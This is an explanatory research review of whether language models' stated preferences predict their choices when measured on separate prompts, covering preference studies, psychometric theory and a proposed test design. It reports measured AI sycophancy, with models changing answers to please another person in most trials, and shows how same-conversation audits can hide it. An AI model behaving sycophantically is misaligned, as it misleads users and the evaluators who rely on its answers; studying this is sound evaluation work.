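# Do language models choose what they say they prefer? Testing self-report against behaviour on separate prompts

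## Self-report, behaviour and what it means for them to be coupled

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually name a preference and give a reason when a user asks which of two tasks they would rather do. A researcher can also offer a model the same two tasks, tell it to pick one, and record the choice. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compare the two results to find out whether a model's stated preferences predict what it will do. However, a model's output depends heavily on the prompt, the text it receives, so the two answers can agree just because the prompts are similar.

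*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) compared self-reported motivation with choices in five older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model rated how motivated it was, from 1 to 100, to do each of 1,305 small tasks. One comment on counting from 1 to 1 billion was "Not motivated due to the repetitive and time-intensive nature", while one on planning a holiday itinerary was "I'm highly motivated because it's a fun and creative task". In separate sessions that didn't include the ratings, the researchers then showed the models 1,500 random pairs of tasks with the instruction "Choose one task and do it." On average, the models chose the tasks they had rated higher. When a model picked the same task on both of two tries, that task had scored about 12 points higher than the other. The software cut off each reply just before work on the chosen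 task would have begun, so the models chose as if they would have to do the task but never did it.

The rating in this experiment is a self-report, which is what a model says about its own preferences, traits or likely conduct when someone asks. A stated preference is a self-report that favours one option over another, such as a rating of 90 for the itinerary and 10 for the counting. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what the model chooses or does in a concrete situation, here from its picking the itinerary. Observers can also look for revealed preferences in text-based games, logs of real conversations and invented but realistic scenarios, all of which Nottingham lists in a blog post.

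A measurement's surface is everything around it: the conversation, the wording, the items, the answer format and the scoring. Two surfaces are disjoint when they share only the thing whose preference the researcher is measuring. Nahum and colleagues separated the conversations and changed the question, but both prompts still contained the same task description word for word and asked for a reply in the same structured format. If a description calls a story "fun", that word appears in both prompts and could raise both the rating and the choice. Published studies mostly refer to separate or independent sessions, which means that the conversations were separate but leaves unclear whether the other elements differed.

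Coupling is a dependence between self-report and behaviour that comes from the model and persists when the two are measured on separate prompts. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) use the term "common-cause coupling" when a stable state of the model shapes both. They contrast it with priming, in which an earlier answer influences a later one because it is still in the conversation. Coupling can also be inverse. On a test of implicit bias, their models gave more stereotyped answers in runs where they reported stronger intentions to avoid bias, and this relation held across separate conversations. Someone who knows the direction of such a dependence can still use it to predict behaviour.

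### How a language model answers

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text until the answer is complete. When the model chooses between two tasks, a single draw between the tokens "1" and "2" may decide the answer. If "1" has a probability of 70% and "2" has a probability of 30%, asking the question ten times, each time in a new conversation, will produce roughly seven choices of the first task and three of the second. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the more likely tokens.

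A single choice is therefore weak evidence of a preference. The repeated trials by Nahum and colleagues are consistent with this. When a model picked one task the first time and the other the second time, its ratings of the two tasks did not differ significantly.

Only the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, carry over from one conversation to the next, and they do not change while people use the model. Within a conversation, an earlier answer can affect a later one because the software gives the model the transcript so far at every turn. A new conversation starts with a new transcript. Some chatbot products have a memory feature that puts notes from earlier conversations into the new prompt, so a researcher has to turn it off or access the model without it.

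Two conversations with the same model are therefore separate. If the developer has not changed the weights in between, the two answers can agree only because of the weights, the settings, text that both prompts contain, or chance. Kocielnik and colleagues kept the temperature, random seed and standing instructions (the "system prompt") the same in both conversations, and started the behavioural task in a new conversation with no record of the questionnaire. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, likewise call for a new conversation for each prompt when a researcher uses a chatbot's web page, because a model will often make its later answers consistent with its earlier ones.

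Psychologists cannot be sure of testing people's behaviour without the influence of an earlier self-report. Someone who fills in a questionnaire about honesty on Monday may well remember it during a test of honesty on Tuesday, and may try to live up to their answers.

### What people say and what people do

Economists and other social scientists have long distinguished stated from revealed preferences because the two often differ. A shopper may say in a survey that she prefers organic milk and then buy cheaper, non-organic milk. According to Gu and colleagues' summary of the literature, stated preferences tend to reflect ideals, intentions or the socially approved answer, while revealed preferences come from choices made under constraints and trade-offs.

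Gu and colleagues applied the distinction to language models. In one of their examples, the general question is whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about occupations. In the matching behavioural prompt, a nurse or an engineer walks into a room, and the model must choose "she" or "he" for that person. Nottingham objects to counting such an answer as gender bias. The objection has force, since a choice reveals a preference only if the options allow the model to express it, and a neutral model would still have to pick one of the two pronouns.

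Psychologists usually measure how well a self-report predicts behaviour with a correlation coefficient, written *r*, which runs from −1 to +1. At +1, the two quantities rise together along an exact straight line; at −1, one falls along an exact straight line as the other rises; at 0, there is no straight-line relation between them. Squaring *r* gives the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.30 accounts for 9%. Even so, Funder (2009) points out in *Persons, behaviors and situations* that correlations of 0.30 to 0.40 are enough to get a yes-or-no prediction right 65 to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

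Correlations for broad personality traits are low. Walter Mischel's 1968 book *Personality and Assessment* put the typical correlation between a trait score from a questionnaire and almost any outside measure at 0.20 to 0.30. Kocielnik and colleagues, citing the same book, write that such correlations rarely exceed about 0.20, which is the bottom of Mischel's range. According to Funder, later work raised the upper limit to 0.40. Mischel's range applied to responses sampled "in a different medium", and he acknowledged that questionnaires often correlate much better with one another.

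*Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate*, an article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, argues that traits predict a person's behaviour at a given moment weakly but predict their typical behaviour over long periods very well. A single observed choice is a poor test of a general disposition in both people and models.

Another remedy was to ask about the behaviour itself. Armitage and Christian, in *From Attitudes to Behaviour*, trace how the weak link between attitudes and behaviour led researchers to study how closely the two measures matched, and to study intentions as the step between them. The theory of planned behaviour, which came out of this work, predicts an action from a person's intention to perform it and how much control they believe they have over it. The intention depends on that sense of control, the person's attitude to the action and perceived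 social pressure.

Armitage and Conner (2001), in *Efficacy of the Theory of Planned Behaviour*, pooled 185 studies and found that the theory accounted for 27% of the variance in behaviour. Kocielnik and colleagues, citing this review, give a correlation of about 0.47 between intention alone and behaviour, which is about 22% of the variance. In an earlier review that Armitage and Conner cite, the correlation varied with the wording of the question, with 0.49 for "I intend to" and 0.57 for "how likely is it that you will".

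These results also depended on how researchers measured the behaviour. The theory accounted for 31% of the variance when people reported their own behaviour, and 21% when the measure was objective or observed. Armitage and Conner describe a 1988 study of tax evasion in which people's attitudes correlated with the evasion they reported but not with the official documents. A human study has a shared surface when the same person reports both attitude and behaviour on a form, because the wish to look honest can affect both answers.

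When a question becomes as specific as the behaviour it is meant to predict, Funder writes, prediction improves almost by definition, but the explanation may become circular. Kocielnik and colleagues quote a broad item, "I see myself as someone who is cautious", and a narrow one that asks whether the model intends to flip cards carefully in a particular card game. A model that endorses the narrow item and then flips cards carefully has shown coupling in that game, but it may not be cautious anywhere else.

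The human figures are at best a rough benchmark for models. Most studies of people compute the correlation across individuals, testing whether those who report stronger intentions act on them more often. Kocielnik and colleagues compute theirs within one model, across about 54 runs that differ in temperature, seed, system prompt and version of the questionnaire. The two correlations measure different variation, so a correlation of 0.47 in a model does not show that its self-reports match its behaviour as well as a person's do.

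### Who relies on self-reports

Developers and evaluators want to know how a model will behave before they deploy it. A questionnaire takes less work than a set of behavioural tests large enough to cover many situations. Kocielnik and colleagues study when a questionnaire can replace such tests, and have in mind models that support clinical decisions, give financial advice or tutor students. They also note that once a model is in use, its statements about itself and its later behaviour rarely occur in the same conversation. A questionnaire that predicts behaviour only while its answers remain in view would therefore be of little help to a hospital. Nahum and colleagues suggest that a model's reported motivation could also be used in training, as an additional signal of the effort and quality to expect from it.

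The other main use concerns the welfare of the models themselves, in case they have interests that matter morally. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025), Anthropic promised to interview each model when deprecating it and to record any preferences it has about the development and deployment of future models, but did not commit to acting on them. It had already tried the procedure on Claude Sonnet 3.6, which expressed generally neutral views on its retirement and asked for, among other things, a standard interview process and more support for users attached to a particular model. Anthropic then wrote a standard protocol and published a support page.

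Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the model expressed interest in sharing its "musings, insights, or creative works", the interviewers suggested a blog, and the model agreed enthusiastically. The company set up a newsletter for the model's essays. The company cautions that the context of such an interview can bias what a model says. Because the interviewers suggested the blog, the model's agreement is weaker evidence of a standing preference than an unprompted request would have been. Offering the model a choice between several pastimes in a fresh conversation would be a useful check.

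In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, an independent paper from a research sprint, Hung (2026) observes that these commitments and the ability of some Claude models to end a distressing conversation both depend on measuring what a model prefers. Those measurements are disputed. Hung compares instruments, which are fixed prompt formats for eliciting a preference, each with its own scoring rule. One group of researchers reported coherent preferences that grew more coherent in larger models. Another group, using a different instrument, found coherent preferences in only 10.4% of the combinations of model and category it tested. The two groups also used different models and outcomes, so we can't tell from their results alone whether the instruments caused the disagreement.

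### The question the test answers

A test on disjoint surfaces checks whether a model's self-report in one setting predicts its choices in another at a level above the agreement floor, which is fixed in advance to allow for chance. If it does, an evaluator has some reason to use the self-report as a forecast, and a company that has interviewed a model has some reason to think the recorded preference would show up outside the interview. If not, the self-report may describe little beyond the conversation that produced it.

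The test cannot show whether the model has experiences. Nahum and colleagues say that a motivation rating does not imply any subjective inner experience, and they draw conclusions only from reports and behaviour. A model might have learned from human writing that people enjoy planning holidays and dread counting to a billion, and both its rating and its choice might follow from that. The coupling would then be real and useful for prediction whether or not the model felt anything. A weak coupling would not show that the model feels nothing either, since people's traits and intentions predict their behaviour only modestly, and nobody takes that as evidence that people have no experiences.

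## Why agreement inside one prompt or conversation can mislead

Several features of a prompt can make a model's self-report and choice agree even when the model has no stable preference. Starting a new conversation removes only some of these features, so a researcher needs to know which one caused the agreement.

### Where false agreement comes from

A model may choose what it said it preferred only to stay consistent with an answer it can still read. For example, a user might ask "How much do you enjoy writing poems, from 1 to 10?", get the answer 8, and then say "Now pick one job: a poem or a product description." People who have just rated something 8 usually go on to choose it, and a model that learned from human writing will tend to do the same. But the 8 may have been due to chance, and if the model had happened to answer 3, it might have picked the product description. Over many runs,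 the ratings and choices would correlate strongly even though neither was stable. A single prompt such as "Say which job you prefer, then do it" has the same problem, because the model can read the first half of its reply while writing the second.

A questionnaire can also act as a weak instruction. Suppose the model rates the statement "I intend to double-check every sum" from 1 to 7 and then gets a page of arithmetic. Reading the statement may by itself make the model check more, whatever rating it gave. Kocielnik and colleagues call this behavioural priming, and point out that it can move the self-report and the behaviour in the same direction. A researcher could distinguish this from consistency with an earlier answer by deleting the model's ratings from the transcript and leaving the statements in. If the extra checking continues, the statements are enough to cause it.

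Some models endorse whatever policy the prompt presents. One version of a questionnaire might read "In this negotiation I intend to hold firm", and another "In this negotiation I intend to give way early". A compliant model rates both statements 6 out of 7, then holds firm after the first version and gives way after the second. A researcher who used only one version would see the model state a strong intention and then act on it. Kocielnik and colleagues call the agreement with both statements self-report compliance, because the ratings follow the prompt and not any lasting property of the model.

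Finally, answers can match because the two questions share their wording, option order or answer scale. Suppose the first is "Which do you prefer, (A) tidying a spreadsheet or (B) writing a limerick?" and the second, in a new conversation, is "Do one of these: (A) tidy a spreadsheet or (B) write a limerick." A model that picks option A four times out of five, whatever A is, will give matching answers 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) even if it has no preference between the tasks. Starting a new conversation doesn't prevent this, because the habit is in the model's weights and both prompts have the layout that triggers it.

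Psychologists call this last problem common method variance, meaning variation that two measures share because a researcher used the same method for both. If a habit of giving high numbers accounts for 30% of the variance in each of two ratings, and the ratings have nothing else in common, they will still correlate at 0.30. Mischel gave 0.30 as the top of the range for correlations between personality questionnaires and outside measures. Common method variance may also explain part of the gap between self-reported and observed behaviour in Armitage and Conner's review.

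### How much the wording and the answer format matter

A model's answers to two questions can agree because the questions share a format, and there is some evidence that models answer differently when the format changes. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) inferred the values of five small open models, before and after alignment training, from short and long answers to DailyDilemmas, a set of 1,360 everyday moral dilemmas. Each dilemma has two possible actions and a list of the human values behind each action. In the short format, the model returned only "Action 1" or "Action 2". In the long format, it wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments and put those that reflected its own values first. The values inferred from the two formats correlated only weakly.

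The change of format may explain only part of the weak agreement. An argument's position in a list is a rough measure of how much weight a model gives a value, and another model, GPT-4o, judged which values each argument expressed. OLMo-7B, one of the models with the weakest agreement between formats, also ordered its values inconsistently when it wrote the long answer several times. Such random variation would lower the correlation even if the format had no effect.

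*Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities* provides stronger evidence because it found a shift in one direction, which noise alone would not be expected to produce. When models answered freely instead of choosing from a list, they moved away from protective values such as harmlessness and towards personal values such as the user's autonomy. A researcher who asked about values in one multiple-choice question and tested them with another could easily miss this shift, even if the two answers agreed.

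Nair and Wang also tested the effect of wording by naming the values in the prompt. In one dilemma, Emma has to decide whether to disclose her health status publicly. The values that favour disclosure include honesty, courage and compassion, while those that favour keeping quiet include independence and privacy. The original prompt gave only the dilemma, and a second prompt added the values that supported each action. The researchers then counted how often the model's decision stayed the same.

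Alignment training generally made decisions more stable under this change, except in Llama 3 8B. Within the Llama 3 and Qwen2 families, larger models also tended to be more stable. However, a sampled answer can change even when the prompt doesn't, so the share of unchanged decisions is hard to interpret without knowing what share stays the same when the model gets the original prompt twice.

If naming a value can change a decision, then a test that asks a model about honesty and then offers it a choice whose options mention honesty may create some of the agreement it finds. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) uses a similar design. It first asks models to state their values, using prompts that draw on two established psychological questionnaires, and then offers two actions, one that agrees with a particular value and one that disagrees with it. It averages the stated values over several prompts,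 which reduces the influence of any single wording on the self-report. But the questions and actions come from the same list of values, so the two measurements share items even if they take place in separate conversations.

### The same questionnaire in one conversation and in two

Kocielnik and colleagues measured the contribution of a shared conversation directly, by running the same questionnaires and tasks both ways. They tested 11 models from 2025 or earlier, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, on four tasks:

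- **Risk.** The model plays 20 rounds of a card game and decides how many cards to turn over, knowing that some bring a reward and others a penalty.
- **Sycophancy.** The model answers 52 moral dilemmas, sees someone else's conflicting opinion on each, and answers again. The score is the share of answers it changes.
- **Honesty.** The model answers 30 factual questions and states its confidence, then reviews its answers and states its confidence again.
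- **Implicit bias.** The model takes a text version of the Implicit Association Test, which measures how strongly someone links social groups with stereotypes, in six domains.

The main questionnaire followed the theory of planned behaviour and had two versions for each task, each presenting a different policy. In the card game, for example, the policies were avoiding losses and seeking gains, and in the sycophancy task they were independent judgment and deferring when uncertain. The model rated its attitude, outside pressure, control and intention on a scale from 1 to 7. Each correlation used about 54 runs, from 27 combinations of temperature, seed and system prompt (three of each), each used with both versions. The behavioural score measured how closely the model's behaviour matched the policy in the questionnaire.

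In the shared condition, the task followed the questionnaire in one conversation, and neither included an instruction to be consistent. In the separate condition, the task began in a new conversation, with no policy visible to the model. The table gives the average correlation between self-report and behaviour in each condition. The last two columns give the correlation between each measurement's values in the shared condition and its values in the separate condition.

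| Task | Self-report | One conversation | Separate conversations | Consistency of self-report | Consistency of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Intention | +0.47 | −0.07 | +0.59 | −0.02 |
| Honesty | Attitude | +0.67 | +0.53 | +0.81 | +0.45 |
| Card-game risk | Intention | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.23 | +0.41 |
| Implicit bias | Intention | −0.59 | −0.66 | +0.52 | +0.98 |

A researcher who had run only the shared condition could have concluded that the models' self-reports agreed with their behaviour. Excluding implicit bias, where the theory predicts no ordinary link, the average correlation was +0.40, within the range for people. Of the 77 combinations of model, task and self-report scale, 41 gave a statistically significant correlation in the expected direction, compared with about two expected by chance.

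In separate conversations, the correlation for sycophancy disappeared and the one for honesty fell a little. The correlation for risk was weak from the start, and its fall was too small to distinguish from chance. With all four tasks pooled, only two of the 11 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a significantly positive correlation, while Qwen3 235B went from +0.72 to −0.14. These pooled figures are a rough guide to any one model because they include implicit bias, where the researchers expected a negative correlation.

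The averages for single tasks also conceal large differences between models. In separate conversations, the honesty correlation averaged +0.53, but it was +0.97 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.95 for Qwen3 235B and +0.86 for Claude Haiku 4.5, and +0.15 or lower for seven of the other eight models. Three models therefore showed a strong link between what they reported about confidence and how they handled it, while most showed little or none.

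### What changed when the questionnaire was gone

Kocielnik and colleagues attribute the collapse on sycophancy to the models' behaviour. The models' answers to the sycophancy questionnaire correlated between the two conditions (+0.59), but their behaviour did not (−0.02). For Qwen3 235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1, the behavioural correlation between conditions was about −0.9, because they hardly ever gave way in the shared conversation and nearly always did in the separate one.

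The models changed their answers to suit the other person 55% of the time with no questionnaire in view, 43% of the time after a questionnaire about deferring when uncertain, and 0% of the time after one about independent judgment. A safety audit that used the independent-judgment questionnaire and then tested the model in the same conversation would have concluded that the model wasn't sycophantic, and would have badly misjudged how it would behave with users.

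The card game shows a milder form of the same effect. With no questionnaire, the models were already cautious and turned over an average of 8.9 cards. The loss-averse version lowered this only slightly, to 8.1, but the gain-seeking version raised it to 18.9. The questionnaire made almost no difference to behaviour on implicit bias.

The researchers divided the shift in self-reports between the two versions by the shift in behaviour, both measured in standard deviations. For sycophancy, the ratings moved by 0.92 standard deviations and the behaviour by 7.50, a ratio of 0.12. The ratio was 0.56 for risk, 2.05 for honesty and 4.07 for implicit bias. The four tasks rank in the same order by the size of their correlation in separate conversations. This fits the explanation that if a questionnaire easily shifts a behaviour, that behaviour won't match the self-report once the questionnaire is gone.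 With only four tasks, though, two unrelated orderings would match one time in 24.

The self-reports were less steady than the diagnosis suggests. Kocielnik and colleagues describe the consistency of the self-reports as high on all four tasks, but for the card game it was only +0.23. The questionnaire came first in the shared conversation, so the model answered it with the same context as in the separate one. Repeating the same questions under the same settings gave a rather different pattern of answers, and self-reports that vary this much can't be expected to agree closely with anything else.

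The correlations also mostly reflect the difference between the two versions of the questionnaire. On sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias, the data points form two separate clouds, one for each version. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore ran a second analysis of the shared conversations. At each setting, they took the difference between the two versions in self-report and in behaviour, and correlated the differences. This removes the effect of a model's general habit of giving high or low ratings. The correlation for risk rose from +0.22 to +0.46. The correlation for sycophancy disappeared (−0.02), so even within a shared conversation there was no evidence that a larger change in stated intention went with a larger change in behaviour. The analysis doesn't suit honesty, because the two honesty policies, calibrated confidence and stable confidence, are not opposites.

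For implicit bias, the correlation changed from −0.59 to +0.16, which affects how the negative correlation can be interpreted. A model might endorse unbiased sorting more strongly than quick, intuitive sorting, then give equally stereotyped answers in both cases. Its answers would match the policy it rated lower and conflict with the one it rated higher, producing a negative correlation even if its behaviour never changed. That stable mismatch between what the model says and does is still worth knowing about before deployment, but it is weaker evidence that a stronger intention to avoid bias in a particular run comes with more biased answers.

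### Specific questions and general ones

The same experiment compared the planned-behaviour questionnaire with the Big Five Inventory, a standard 44-item personality test that uses general statements to measure openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In the shared conversation, for each of the three tasks other than implicit bias, the best Big Five trait correlated with behaviour at only +0.06 or +0.07, compared with +0.22 to +0.67 for the planned-behaviour items. Of the 88 combinations of model, task and trait, three were statistically significant, and two of those were in the wrong direction. The Big Five results were no better in separate conversations.

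The planned-behaviour items had the advantage of naming the behaviour in the task, which Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge and defend as what they wanted to test. In a shared conversation, naming the behaviour also gives the model a stronger hint about how to behave, so the comparison can't show whether these items did better because they were better questions or because they were stronger primes. In separate conversations, which remove the hint, the planned-behaviour items still reached +0.53 on honesty, while no Big Five trait exceeded 0.07 in absolute value on any task.

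The Big Five scores were also unlikely to predict behaviour in this design. When the researchers repeated the questionnaire at the same setting, a model's openness scores correlated with its earlier ones at +0.01, and the correlations for the other four traits were between +0.02 and +0.10, so the differences between runs were almost pure noise. Differences between models were more informative in one case, because models that rated themselves higher on neuroticism took fewer risks in the card game. However, models that rated themselves as more open showed more implicit bias, the opposite of what the researchers expected. With only 11 models, neither result is secure.

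Scores on the Big Five questionnaire didn't predict the models' behaviour, but filling it in changed how they behaved. Its statements don't mention card games or deferring to other people's opinions, yet models that had just filled it in turned over an average of 13.2 cards, compared with 8.9 otherwise. They also changed their answers to suit the other person 17% of the time instead of 55%. Confidence ratings also moved more, and only implicit bias stayed roughly the same. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that the questionnaire makes traits and values salient, and that the model then continues from there. So using a general questionnaire doesn't prevent priming, and a low correlation within a conversation doesn't mean that the two measurements didn't affect each other.

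### What the separate conversations still had in common

Although the conversations in this experiment were separate, each pair used the same settings and system prompt. The system prompt was empty, "You are a helpful assistant." or "Respond to instructions.", and the researchers think these variants shifted the planned-behaviour answers and helped make them repeatable. A prompt that tells a model to respond to instructions could also affect how readily it gives way to someone else. Some of the remaining correlation may therefore come from the system prompt. The planned-behaviour items also describe the task that follows, so the two conversations overlap in subject and probably in some wording.

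The design also doesn't show which part of the shared conversation changed the model's behaviour, because moving the task to a new conversation removes both the questionnaire's text and the model's own answers. The shift after the Big Five shows that a model's behaviour can change without its having read a policy, but not whether the statements or the model's replies to them caused the change.

### When a shared conversation is the right test

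Some researchers deliberately keep a model's questionnaire answers in context when it makes a later choice, as in a 2026 study of privacy and prosociality (the inclination to help others). This can show whether the model acts on attitudes it has just expressed, including when two of them conflict. Even if it does, that would not show that the model held those attitudes before it was asked, or that it would act on them in a conversation that began differently.

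An attitude stated in the prompt can steer a model regardless of who wrote it. In *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities*, putting a detailed ranking of values in the system prompt brought the models' behaviour 14% closer to that ranking. The researchers chose the ranking, so the improvement measures how well the models follow a prompt. When a model answers a questionnaire earlier in the conversation, the ranking comes from the model itself, but it may steer later behaviour in much the same way.

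Kocielnik and colleagues defend using a shared conversation as a best case. If a self-report can't predict behaviour even when the model can see what it said, there seems little reason to run the harder test with separate conversations. A shared conversation is therefore a sensible first screen for a new questionnaire, but it doesn't set a strict upper limit on the correlation. The pooled correlation rose from +0.38 to +0.66 for Llama 3.3 70B when the conversations were separate, and from −0.53 to about +0.10 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For some models, seeing the questionnaire seems to disturb a relation between self-report and behaviour that exists without it.

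A shared conversation is also the realistic test for some products. A student may ask a tutoring model how it plans to handle mistakes, then work through an hour of exercises in the same chat. A character description or memory note can also keep earlier statements in the model's context. In this experiment, character descriptions made self-reports steadier but did not restore their link to behaviour across conversations. On their project page, Kocielnik and colleagues recommend validating the questionnaire, the task and the conversational setting together, so a tutoring company should test its model with the opening exchange included.

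A hospital's doctors, by contrast, will keep starting new conversations. The hospital could paste the independent-judgment questionnaire into each one, which might well make the model less sycophantic. But it would then be using the questionnaire as an instruction, and it would have to test whether the effect lasts through a long consultation, because the experiment ran the task immediately after the questions.

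## How to separate the two measurements

A self-report and a choice can share six things besides the preference itself: the conversation, the system prompt and settings, the wording, the items, the answer format and the scorer. A researcher can go through these one at a time, starting with the easiest, and use a different one for each measurement. Each change removes a different source of false agreement. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959), an article about psychological tests, treats the independence of two measurements as a matter of degree. Agreement between two nearly identical methods shows only that a measurement is reliable, meaning that it comes out the same twice, while agreement between two very different methods gives some reason to think that both measure the intended trait.

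### From separate conversations to separate scorers

Separate conversations remove only priming by the questionnaire and the model's tendency to stay consistent with an answer it can still read. Ideally, each question, including each rating, gets its own conversation. If a model rates 36 tasks in one conversation, an accidental 90 for the first can pull the next few up or down, so the ratings depend partly on the order of the list.

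A shared system prompt can make the two measurements agree even when the conversations are separate. If it describes the model as "a playful creative partner", it will probably raise both the model's rating of poetry and the share of poems it picks. To prevent this, a researcher can draw a system prompt at random for each conversation from a varied set. Leaving the prompt blank is simpler, but the result may not hold under a company's own prompt. Temperature doesn't favour one task over another, but a very low setting can make a 51% lean look like a firm choice. Running both measurements at more than one temperature guards against that. These steps don't remove agreement caused by similarities between the questions themselves.

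Wording the self-report and choice prompts differently removes agreement caused by a shared phrase, such as the word "fun" in a task description. Averaging a self-report over ten paraphrases makes it less dependent on any one of them, but it doesn't separate the measurements if "fun" is in all ten and in the choice prompt. Rewording also doesn't change the task itself.

If the rating and the choice involve the same task, that task's quirks can affect both. Suppose the only data-cleaning job on a list is a spreadsheet of hospital deaths. A model might rate it low and avoid it because of the deaths. The researcher would be right that the model dislikes that spreadsheet but wrong to conclude that it dislikes cleaning data. Using a different spreadsheet for each measurement removes this problem, but both must be examples of the same kind of task. The result then applies to that kind of task,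 not to a particular spreadsheet.

Using different answer formats for the two measurements guards against habits such as picking the first option, saying yes or giving high numbers. Campbell and Fiske call every test a "trait-method unit" because a score reflects both the trait being measured and the method used to measure it. If the self-report is a number and the choice is a finished piece of work, one such habit can't easily produce both.

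The last shared element is the scorer. Many studies use another language model as a judge, and a judge that reads both a model's description of itself and its behaviour may see the same trait in both because of its own bias. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) took two precautions when scoring 2,500 responses to behavioural prompts. No judge rated models from its own provider, so only GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 rated Google's Gemma 3 and Gemini models. The study also used human ratings as the main measure, because language-model judges may share biases with the models they rate.

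Even when all six elements differ, the two measurements can agree by chance or because of something in the model other than the preference being tested. For example, a model that favours whatever looks quickest may rate short poems highly and also choose them.

### A complete design for preferences between tasks

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's ratings of twelve kinds of short writing task predict which ones it chooses. The numbers below are an example, but the order of the steps matters.

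1. Write the list of tasks. The twelve kinds might include light verse, data cleaning, translation and replies to complaints. Write six examples of each, similar in length and difficulty, and assign three at random to the ratings and three to the choices.
2. Ask for the ratings in fresh conversations. Each conversation contains one example and asks, in one of four wordings, how much the model would like to do it, from 0 to 100. With five repeats of each version, this takes 720 conversations.
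3. Offer pairs of tasks in other conversations, worded as ordinary work: "Two jobs are waiting and there is time for one. Please do one of them and send back the result." The prompt doesn't mention liking or preferring. Twelve kinds make 66 pairs, and each pair appears with three different combinations of examples.
4. Let the model finish the job it picks, and record which job it did.
5. Show each combination in both orders.
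6. Repeat each version five times, which brings the number of choices to 1,980.
7. Fix the scoring rule in writing. The self-report score for a kind of task might be its median rating, and the choice score the share of its trials in which the model did it. The rule also has to cover replies that do both jobs or neither, and state the agreement floor.
8. Join the two data sets. Until this point, the ratings and choices stay in separate files under code numbers.

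Averaging the results from both orders cancels out a habit of picking whichever job comes first. A model that takes the first job 80% of the time, whatever it is, will choose the poem in 80% of trials when the poem comes first and 20% when it comes second. The average is 50%, which correctly suggests no preference. A model that picks the poem 70% of the time in either order averages 70%. The researcher should also keep the results for each order, because a model that picks at random would average 50% too.

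The design resembles the one Nahum and colleagues used, with separate sessions, repeated choices and an instruction to do the chosen task. Scoring the finished work as well as the stated choice catches a model that names one task and then does the other. Because the work shows which task the model chose, the reply needs no "1" or "2", so a preference for one of those labels can't affect the score. However, the run takes longer and costs more.

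When the choice is worded as ordinary work, a model may choose to answer a complaint rather than write a limerick because an angry customer seems more urgent, which may have little to do with what it prefers. The tasks should therefore have similar deadlines and stakes. Some choices will still reflect a guess about what the user needs, and a researcher could measure this by asking the model, in separate conversations, which task is more urgent.

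Fixing the scoring rule before joining the data stops the researcher from choosing, perhaps without noticing, whichever rule makes the two measurements agree. If five independent rules each had a 5% chance of showing agreement where none existed, the chance of at least one false agreement would be about 23%. Real scoring rules overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but still above 5%. The researcher should also mix the ratings and choices over the same few days and record the model's exact version, because an update between the two would mean testing two different models.

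### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

The design above can show that ratings and choices agree. To find out whether they agree about a particular preference, a researcher has to measure at least two preferences, each in at least two ways. Campbell and Fiske proposed arranging all the correlations in a multitrait-multimethod matrix. In the invented example below, a researcher has used both ratings and choices to measure how much 30 models favour creative work and how much they favour short jobs. Every figure is a correlation across the models. Those in brackets are reliabilities, the correlation of a measurement with a repeat of itself.

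| | Creative, rated | Short, rated | Creative, chosen | Short, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative, rated | (0.90) | | | |
| Short, rated | 0.35 | (0.85) | | |
| Creative, chosen | **0.60** | 0.10 | (0.80) | |
| Short, chosen | 0.15 | **0.55** | 0.25 | (0.80) |

The figures in bold are correlations between ratings and choices for the same preference. Campbell and Fiske first require these to be significantly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing. They should also be higher than the correlations between different preferences measured by different methods, here 0.10 and 0.15. More strictly, they should exceed the correlations between different preferences measured by the same method, here 0.35 for ratings and 0.25 for choices. The préferences should also relate to one another in the same pattern whichever methods the researcher uses, which takes at least three preferences to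 check. Agreement between methods is called convergent validity, and the other requirements test discriminant validity, which is the measure's ability to tell one preference from another.

If the two ratings correlated at 0.75 instead of 0.35, and nothing else changed, models that rated creative work highly would mostly rate short jobs highly too. A habit of giving high numbers would probably explain this, because the models' choices of creative work and short jobs are only weakly linked. If instead the rating of creative work correlated at 0.58 with choosing short jobs, the 0.60 in the table would be poor evidence of a preference for creative work, because the rating would predict an unrelated choice almost as well.

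Few of the psychological tests that Campbell and Fiske examined met all these requirements. In 1934 data on schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. Campbell and Fiske thought that in research on individual differences, sharing a method typically affects correlations more than sharing a trait. They also noted that the matrix remains useful when a researcher can't fully separate the two methods. Overlap raises all the correlations between the methods, including those for unrelated traits, so the gap between the bold figures and their neighbours is still informative.

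*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applied the first three requirements to language models that simulate users with different personalities, using three methods to measure six traits. On its main data set, 99% of 360 tests showed significant agreement between two methods, but only 68% met all three requirements. On two other data sets, creative imagination and intellectual curiosity were the hardest traits to distinguish from the rest, which is unsurprising given how close they are in meaning. However, the correlations were across 75 simulated personalities, and a simulator normally gets its personality from the prompt. The agreement therefore shows that a model can play a part consistently across methods, not that it has a preference of its own.

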